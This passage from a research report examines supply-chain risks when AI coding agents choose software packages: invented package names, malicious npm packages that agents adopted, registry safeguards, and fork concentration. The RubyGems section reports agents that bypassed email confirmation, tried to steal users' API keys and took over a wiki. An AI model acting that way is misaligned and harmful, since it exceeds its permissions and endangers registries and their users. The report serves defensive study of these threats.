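| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
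|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected answers partly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in the test with downloadable weights, did about as well as the others, so at least one open model has closed the earlier gap with commercial models.

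Commercial models may have improved little since 2024. Churilov's earlier method, which relied on the original study's package lists, gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1% for the same answers. The new method excludes several false alarms, such as correct import statements for packages whose registry name differs. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

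These rates are for models answering from memory, and there appears to be no comparable 2026 rate for agents that can search a registry. Park tested 2025 versions of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by hand on ten Python tasks. The agents invented about half as many package names as models working alone, and Cursor, which Park connected to live search tools, invented the fewest. But Park chose the ten tasks out of 100 on which the models had done worst. The models alone would probably have done somewhat better on a second attempt, so the agents' advantage may be smaller than it looks.

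A wrong package name redirects an install only if somebody has registered that name. Otherwise the install fails, and the agent can look for something else. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Some of the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, so the figure may not describe ordinary use. Churilov's rates leave out this kind of error because they count a name as invented only if no package has it.

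A new fork that is absent from models' training data could in principle still be recommended from its first day if its operator published it under a name that models already invent. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one package could attract users of several companies' models. However, these names get only about one mention for every 74 answers. More than half differ by a single character from the name of an existing package, which is probably the one the user needs.

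Within about six months, people had published packages under only 25 (1.1%) of 2,282 names that models had invented. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others. Churilov's list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public during this period. Names on the list were no more likely to be used for a package than similar unpublished names, but the groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect.

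Models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. This shows that a model can keep recommending a name after its package is gone. If an upstream project gave up its name and the registry let someone else register it, models might recommend the new owner's package, and existing users might install it too.

### How react-codeshift spread

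In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes how an invented package name spread through files written for agents. On 17 October 2025, the GitHub repository wshobson/agents received 47 AI-written skill files in a single commit, apparently without human review. At least two contained commands to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist.

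The name seems to combine the names of two real tools that update old code automatically, jscodeshift for JavaScript in general and react-codemod for React. The commands used npx, which runs a package and offers to download it first if it isn't installed, so an agent that followed the instructions would request react-codeshift from npm.

By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories mentioned it. Nearly all were direct forks of the original repository, and about 100 kept the file at the same path. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories. Others had moved it to new folders or translated it into Japanese, and one had changed npx to Bun's equivalent command without noticing that the package didn't exist.

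Eriksen published an empty package under the name and watched its downloads. It had about 74 on the first day, mostly from automated mirrors and security scanners, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Downloads of an unused name normally fall to zero after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but the count would also include people running the same command, and a single user could account for several of the 12 later downloads.

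The number of repositories is much larger than the number of people who chose to use the package. Forking a repository copies every file in it, including skills that the new owner may never open. An agent loads a skill only for a relevant task, in this case updating an old React project. The command had also failed for everyone who tried it during the previous three months, yet the error remained in hundreds of copies. Somebody would probably have corrected it if many people had been using these skills.

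Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow". The incident shows that a machine-written mistake can reach many projects and cause some installs even if the package isn't popular. But the fourth link would require installs to cause the copying, and here they did not, because the file spread while the package had no users.

Commands written into documentation and scripts can send many more installs to the wrong package. For *npx Confusion*, Eriksen registered 128 npm names that appeared in commands but had never belonged to a package. They received 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three names accounted for 79% of them. Many of the commands omitted part of the real package's name or used the name of the program inside it. Downloads fell over the Christmas holidays, which suggests much of the traffic came from ordinary work. npm rejected some other names Eriksen tried because they were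 too close to existing ones, but this check did not block these 128.

The most requested name was openapi-generator-cli, which people used when they wanted @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. It appeared in about 650 GitHub search results, less than three times the number of repositories that mentioned react-codeshift. Yet it had 3,994 downloads in one week, more than 200 times react-codeshift's rate after the first day. Developers and automated builds may routinely run commands containing this name, while most copies of a skill file go unused. Measuring the spread of agent-maintained forks would therefore require counting installs as well as mentions.

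### A malicious package in an agent-assisted commit

Agents may also install a package because it appears to do exactly what they need. The security company ReversingLabs found an example in openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trading program. On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added the package @solana-launchpad/sdk. That package depended on another, @validate-sdk/v2, which was described as a data-checking tool but stole passwords and other secrets.

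ReversingLabs named the wider campaign PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages. The packages meant to attract developers had useful-looking functions and no harmful code of their own, but they depended on other packages that did the stealing. When npm removed one of the harmful packages on 7 October 2025, the group published an identical replacement the same day and then updated @solana-launchpad/sdk to depend on it.

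The maintainer of an intermediate package could use the same kind of update to move its users from an upstream dependency to a fork. A legitimate maintainer might do this to get a security fix.

ReversingLabs also claims that the packages were more successful with AI agents than with people, and it suspects that the group wrote the packages' detailed documentation to appeal to agents. Besides the trading program, it gives one other example, from January 2026, when an agent called Zora reported on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, that it had used @solana-launchpad/sdk because the package contained a function it needed. Two examples can't establish that agents are easier to fool than people, particularly without a count of how many of each considered the packages and rejected them.

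The co-author label also doesn't show whether Claude found the package itself or the developer asked for it by name. Zora's explanation is better evidence that an agent can pick an obscure package because it fits the task. Models similarly favoured closely matching descriptions in Blankenstein and colleagues' experiments. @solana-launchpad/sdk was only a few months old and had no established reputation, so an agent-maintained fork might attract some agents in the same way, especially if it offered a function that upstream lacked.

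### Redirections that last

Some wrong names draw installs for years. The Ruby package bundle, registered in 2011, installs bundler for people who meant to install that instead, and people have downloaded it 8 million times. On PyPI, a deprecated package called sklearn, which directs users to scikit-learn, still had about 1.77 million downloads in the 30 days before Bagmar and Saraf checked in June 2026. Based on Probabl's annual figure for scikit-learn, sklearn receives roughly 1% as many downloads as scikit-learn.

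Names and defaults can therefore redirect many installs, sometimes for a long time. But bundle and sklearn send users back to the original project, so these downloads don't count as adoption of a competing one. The owner of either name could presumably send users to a fork instead, though they would have good reason to complain and the registry might intervene.

The false torchtriton was much closer to a working fork. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reports that the package included the functions PyTorch normally used, with data-stealing code added. A program could therefore keep working after the switch, and the copy was downloaded thousands of times over several days. Nobody had chosen the copy or come to rely on anything it added, and the redirection ended as soon as PyTorch discovered it and renamed the dependency.

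In none of these incidents did users knowingly stay with a working copy. @solana-launchpad/sdk stayed available for months while npm removed its dependencies, but ReversingLabs identified only two users, and neither appears to have known what it contained. A stronger precedent would be a fork that gained users through a default or a mistaken name and kept them after they learned of the change and could easily return to upstream.

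## Which safeguards would interrupt the process

Companies already have several ways to stop an agent from installing a malicious package. These defences do little to stop usage from concentrating among a few suppliers, because they examine one package or release at a time and a well-made agent-maintained fork would pass most of them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Harmful code it misses | Link it weakens |
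|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Fixes the version and contents of every package | Anything harmful in the recorded version | None, though it slows change |
| Approved-package list | Limits agents to packages that people have accepted | Later harmful releases of an accepted package | Agents make the choice |
| Disabled install scripts | Stops packages from running code during installation | Code that runs when a program loads the package | None |
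| Waiting period | Refuses a release until it has been public for a set time | Anything that nobody detects in time | None |
| Provenance attestation | Gives a signed record of where a package was built | Attacks on the recorded repository or build | None |
| Registry check | Looks up a name or version before an install | Harmful packages with unremarkable records | Depends on the rule |

### What the usual defences do to a fork

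A lockfile protects whatever dependencies a project already uses, so once an agent has added a fork and committed the change, the lockfile pins the fork just as it pinned the upstream package.

An approved-package list does more, because people make the choice before the agent starts work. In the earlier example with k = 2, b = 4 and a = 0.9, lists that took over half of the agents' choices would remove the tipping point. But somebody has to review each package while developers wait. A list can also concentrate use. If thousands of companies bought the same list from one vendor, or approved the same registry of agent-patched packages, they could depend more on one supplier than if their agents had chosen the packages.

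An automatic rule takes less work to maintain than a list. For instance, a company could block any package with fewer than a thousand weekly downloads, which would stop many misspelt and invented names. Such a rule would make agents more sensitive to popularity, much as a higher k does in the equation. It would make it harder for new forks to start, but it would also protect a fork that had already displaced upstream from newcomers.

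Waiting periods, also called cooldowns, give scanners and researchers time to find malicious releases before most users install them. The test version of gem.coop, a Ruby package server created by former maintainers and operators of RubyGems.org, hides new releases for 48 hours. Developers turn this on by changing one line of a manifest to get their packages from gem.coop instead of RubyGems.org. People run both services and the packages are the same, but the example shows how easily a project can change its registry, and that a security feature can be the reason. According to Tagwerker (2026), in *Rails World '26*, RubyGems.org maintainers have also worked on cooldown support in the past year, so developers who want a waiting period may no longer have to switch in the future.

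Attestations would do little to slow a fork. If the operator builds each release from the fork's public repository, every signature will be valid. Attestations could help an agent find that repository and see what the fork changed, but only if someone has told the agent to look.

### Blocking old versions

*YUL*, a paper by researchers at KTH in Stockholm, tests a registry check for coding agents. It runs as a hook, a program that the agent's software calls before taking an action. When an agent tries to write a manifest or run an install command that names a version, the hook looks up the package's latest release. It blocks older versions, ranges that exclude the latest release and packages that don't exist. The agent then receives a message explaining what to fix and tries again.

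The researchers wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems, based on the most-downloaded packages. The prompts asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted every task three times with the hook and three times without it. The table omits runs in which the agent did not declare the expected package.

| Ecosystem | Opus, outdated without hook | DeepSeek, outdated without hook | Opus, corrected with hook | DeepSeek, corrected with hook |
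|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | none needed | none needed |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | none needed | none needed |
| All | 42 of 146 | 54 of 139 | 39 of 42 | 52 of 54 |

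Much of the problem comes from GitHub Actions, where projects refer to reusable build steps by version. GitHub Actions has no install command that looks up the current version, so the agents typed old ones from memory. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version of the expected package on npm or PyPI, because they either used commands that fetch the latest release or wrote open-ended version ranges.

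In 21 of 30 npm runs without the hook, Opus declared no dependency. Many of npm's most-downloaded packages are small utilities, so the agent may have found it easier to write the code itself, a choice that no version check affects.

The hook checks whether a version is outdated, not who maintains the package. An abandoned library passes because its last release is still its latest. A fork also passes, and so does a malicious package published a minute ago. Bagmar and Saraf's broader hook blocks install commands that name misspelt, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios, but it doesn't inspect versions that an agent writes directly into a manifest.

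A hook can also influence an agent more than its designers intend. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's messages were an attack, because they suggested releases newer than its training data and arrived as unexplained tool errors. Opus followed the same suggestions without voicing suspicion. Claude Code had labelled them as hook feedback, which its built-in instructions tell the model to treat as coming from the user. A hook that replied with the name of a different package could therefore probably redirect installs very effectively, whether a company used it to keep agents on upstream or a vendor used it to move them to a fork.

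### When the latest version is too new

YUL's rule against outdated versions conflicts with a waiting period for new releases. Suppose a library released version 3.0.6 yesterday and the company makes everyone wait two days before installing new releases. If the agent writes 3.0.5, YUL blocks it as outdated, and if the agent writes 3.0.6, the package manager won't install it.

A range such as "3.0.5 or later" satisfies both rules. YUL accepts the range because it includes 3.0.6, and the package manager can install 3.0.5 until the two days have passed. This doesn't work for GitHub Actions, where YUL requires one exact commit. YUL could solve the problem more generally by treating the newest release that has completed the waiting period as the latest. If the hook consulted an index that hides newer releases, as gem.coop's test server does, the two rules would agree automatically.

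If attackers take over a popular package, their release is the latest one until somebody removes it, and YUL would steer agents to it. But a waiting period leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer. A short wait with an exception for security fixes seems reasonable, provided the exception requires an independent advisory. Otherwise attackers could describe their release as a fix.

### Trusted releases that were not safe

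Checks that depend on a package's origin or reputation failed in several incidents in 2026. In the Mini Shai-Hulud attack in May, attackers released compromised packages with valid attestations. An attestation can be accurate even when the package is compromised, because it records where the build took place, and an attacker who gets into that build receives a genuine signature.

The attack reached OpenAI through TanStack, a common open-source library. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone accessed user data or altered the company's software. OpenAI nevertheless replaced its security certificates and told Mac users to update their applications by 12 June. A lockfile from before the attack would have kept a project on the earlier version, and a waiting period before installing new releases would have helped if researchers found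 the harmful ones before it ended.

The package codexui-android was useful before it turned malicious. An agent that tested it before then would have had good reason to accept it, and an approved list might have included it. The same could happen to a fork if its owner sells it or loses control of an account. A review before adoption therefore needs to cover how the company will notice a later change of owner or behaviour.

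npm's Trusted Publishing had a different weakness. It lets a project's automated build publish a package without a stored password. According to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, the system recognised a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. In principle, someone who obtained a name that its owner had given up could have inherited permission to publish. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

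An attacker could have used the flaw to spread malware, and a fork's operator could have used it to replace the upstream project under that project's name. Users would have received the fork as an ordinary update, and a model's preference for the familiar name would have led to more installs. There is no evidence that anyone did this. Permanent IDs are a rare defence that helps against both harms, since they make it harder to take over the users attached to a name.

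### The RubyGems flood

The checks that developers run before installing a package would not have stopped the flood of packages on RubyGems in May 2026, because the packages worked without anyone installing them. They exploited RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for new Ruby packages. Its documentation tool runs a script if a package contains one in the right place, so anyone who published such a package could run code on the site's servers. *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an analysis of the exploit by Aaron Patterson, a contributor to the Ruby language.

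Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attribute the packages to agents inside OpenAI. They date the first package to 5 May and count more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new users on 12 May, removed more than 500 packages the next day and reopened registration on 16 May. Five more packages appeared later in May and 83 in June. Mend, a company that helps secure RubyGems, reports in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that tens of thousands of packages came from thousands of accounts. Kitts and colleagues counted packages they link to OpenAI's agents, which may explain part of the difference.

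Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. Anyone could have added those letters, so they are weak evidence of a link to OpenAI. Better evidence is the packages' overlap with an earlier incident, in which agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange answers. Lakshmanan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* that the packages published in June sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages sought different files, mostly from British councils, but 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents also used heavily. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that this overlap is the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

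OpenAI then confirmed its agents' involvement. In a statement in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), it said they had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". But Kitts and colleagues report that the agents bypassed the registry's email confirmation to create accounts and tried to steal users' API keys through a previously unreported vulnerability. They don't know whether the attempt succeeded. In a code comment that Willison reproduces, one agent described the code as a "malicious crawler". Kitts and colleagues had only the published packages, not the agents' reasoning, so they can't explain why the agents chose this approach.

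The defences that mattered were on the servers. RubyDoc.info could run each documentation build in an isolated environment without internet access, and RubyGems could limit how many packages a new account may publish. RubyGems' emergency measure prevented all newcomers from registering for four days, including anyone who wanted to publish a fork. If agents keep flooding registries, permanent restrictions on new accounts would favour established publishers, whether people or agents run their projects.

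The flood shows how hard it is to identify agent activity from outside, though it isn't evidence that agents send users to agent-made packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that nobody knew who was responsible, and the public attribution came four months later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems in May, two months before Hugging Face* (2026), even then RubyGems could not tell who had written the packages.

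### Deciding whether to adopt one fork

Careful reviewers would check for more than malware. Suppose a company's accounting program uses an old library to read bank statements. A scanner reports a vulnerability in the library, and a coding agent proposes an agent-maintained fork that fixes it.

The reviewer first checks the fork's lineage. The fork shares upstream's commit history up to upstream's last release, 26 months ago, and an attestation links the published package to the fork's repository. Upstream's maintainer has archived the original without naming a successor. These facts confirm that the fork is a real continuation of abandoned code, though the original maintainer hasn't endorsed it. If upstream had released its own fix, the company could have updated to that instead.

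The next step is to compare the fork with upstream. The security fix takes 30 lines, but the fork has changed 4,000. The agent runs upstream's old tests against the fork, and they pass. It also lists two new functions and a new dependency from the same operator, which those tests can't cover. A person reads the fix and any changed code that opens files or contacts the internet. The new dependency deserves particular attention because the company would be adopting two packages from this operator instead of one.

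Agents write and merge most of the fork's changes, but one named person controls its releases and answers security reports. The reviewer learns that nobody could take over if that person left or stopped paying for the agents. This is a serious weakness in a library that handles financial records.

The fork fixed its last four vulnerabilities in a median of three days, while upstream has fixed none since its final release. A quick fix can still be wrong, so the agent reproduces the reported attack on the old library and confirms that it fails on the fork.

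Finally, the reviewer checks how hard it would be to stop using the fork. Returning to upstream takes a one-line edit but would restore the vulnerability. The practical alternatives are a competing library or a private copy of the fork's last good release. The agent tries the competing library on a separate branch and has to change 11 files to make the program work. Switching would take about a day, including review.

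The company decides to use the fork for now. It records the exact version and avoids the two new functions so that leaving the fork won't become harder. It also schedules a check every three months for a new owner, slower fixes or renewed work on upstream. If upstream had been healthier, or if the fork had no named person behind it, it would have been better to copy the 30-line fix into a private version.

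This review deals with malicious code and limits how hard it would be for the company to leave, but it can't prevent concentration. Ten thousand companies could each make the same sensible decision and end up depending on one person who has no successor, without any of them knowing how many others depend on that person.

### Making concentration visible

In the earlier equation, a fork grows without any malicious packages, so removing them all would not stop it. Safeguards against concentration have to show where installs are going and why, or make it easier for users to install from another source.

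A lineage label would be a standard registry field naming the project a fork came from and the point where it split off. An agent could then compare the fork with the original before choosing, and researchers could count movement between them, which they can't do in existing studies of dependencies. Stufft's proposal for linking the same project across registries suggests that registries could hold such a record. Publishers could fill in the field easily, but some would leave it blank or make false claims. Registries could detect many plain copies by comparing code. Rewrites such as vinext would be much harder to classify, and somebody would have to settle disputes.

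Registries could publish facts that users can act on, such as who may release a version, how many people review changes and how long security fixes take. A label marking projects as agent-maintained would be less reliable, because projects use agents to very different degrees and can hide that they do. It could also discourage agents from choosing a good fork, since models in Haverals and Martin's experiment rated passages lower when they were labelled as AI-written.

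Disclosing ranking rules would help where such rules exist. A registry can explain how it orders search results, and an agent's provider can publish its default registries, its package-related instructions and its ownership ties to any supplier. These disclosures would be inexpensive, but they would also help operators tailor packages to the rules. For example, a flood of empty packages followed when tea.xyz began rewarding popularity measures.

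A model's learned preferences aren't written down anywhere, so its provider can't disclose them in the same way. The provider could instead test each new version on a standard set of package choices, including choices between a fork and its upstream project, and publish the results. It would be better for an independent tester to do this, because a provider that owns a package tool has an interest in the outcome. The tests would need new questions regularly, because old ones might end up in training data.

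Data on what agents install would be the most useful and probably the hardest to collect. Adebayo reports a rare measurement by Bloom, which found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company device and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. Bloom also reports two to three direct installs a day on developer machines. That is less than 100 a month, so the figures are consistent only if the daily rate is per agent. Bloom sells security to the companies it studied, and its counts don't show whether an agent or a person picked each package.

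Registries could collect better figures if agents identified themselves in each download request. Package managers would have to pass that information on, and agents would need to mark whether the user had named the package. Companies might object, since installs can reveal what they are building, but registries could publish only monthly totals and leave out small numbers. Private mirrors would still hide many downloads, and operators could fake others. Even partial data would give a rough estimate of the share of downloads in which an agent chose the package, and would show whether agents were moving to a fork faster than people were.

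Publishing the data could also strengthen the feedback it is meant to reveal, because agents might start choosing packages that are popular with other agents. Registries could reduce this risk by releasing the data some months late and keeping it out of the package pages and search results that agents read. The delay would matter little to researchers studying a shift over several years, but it could hide a sudden one, such as an agent provider changing its default registry.
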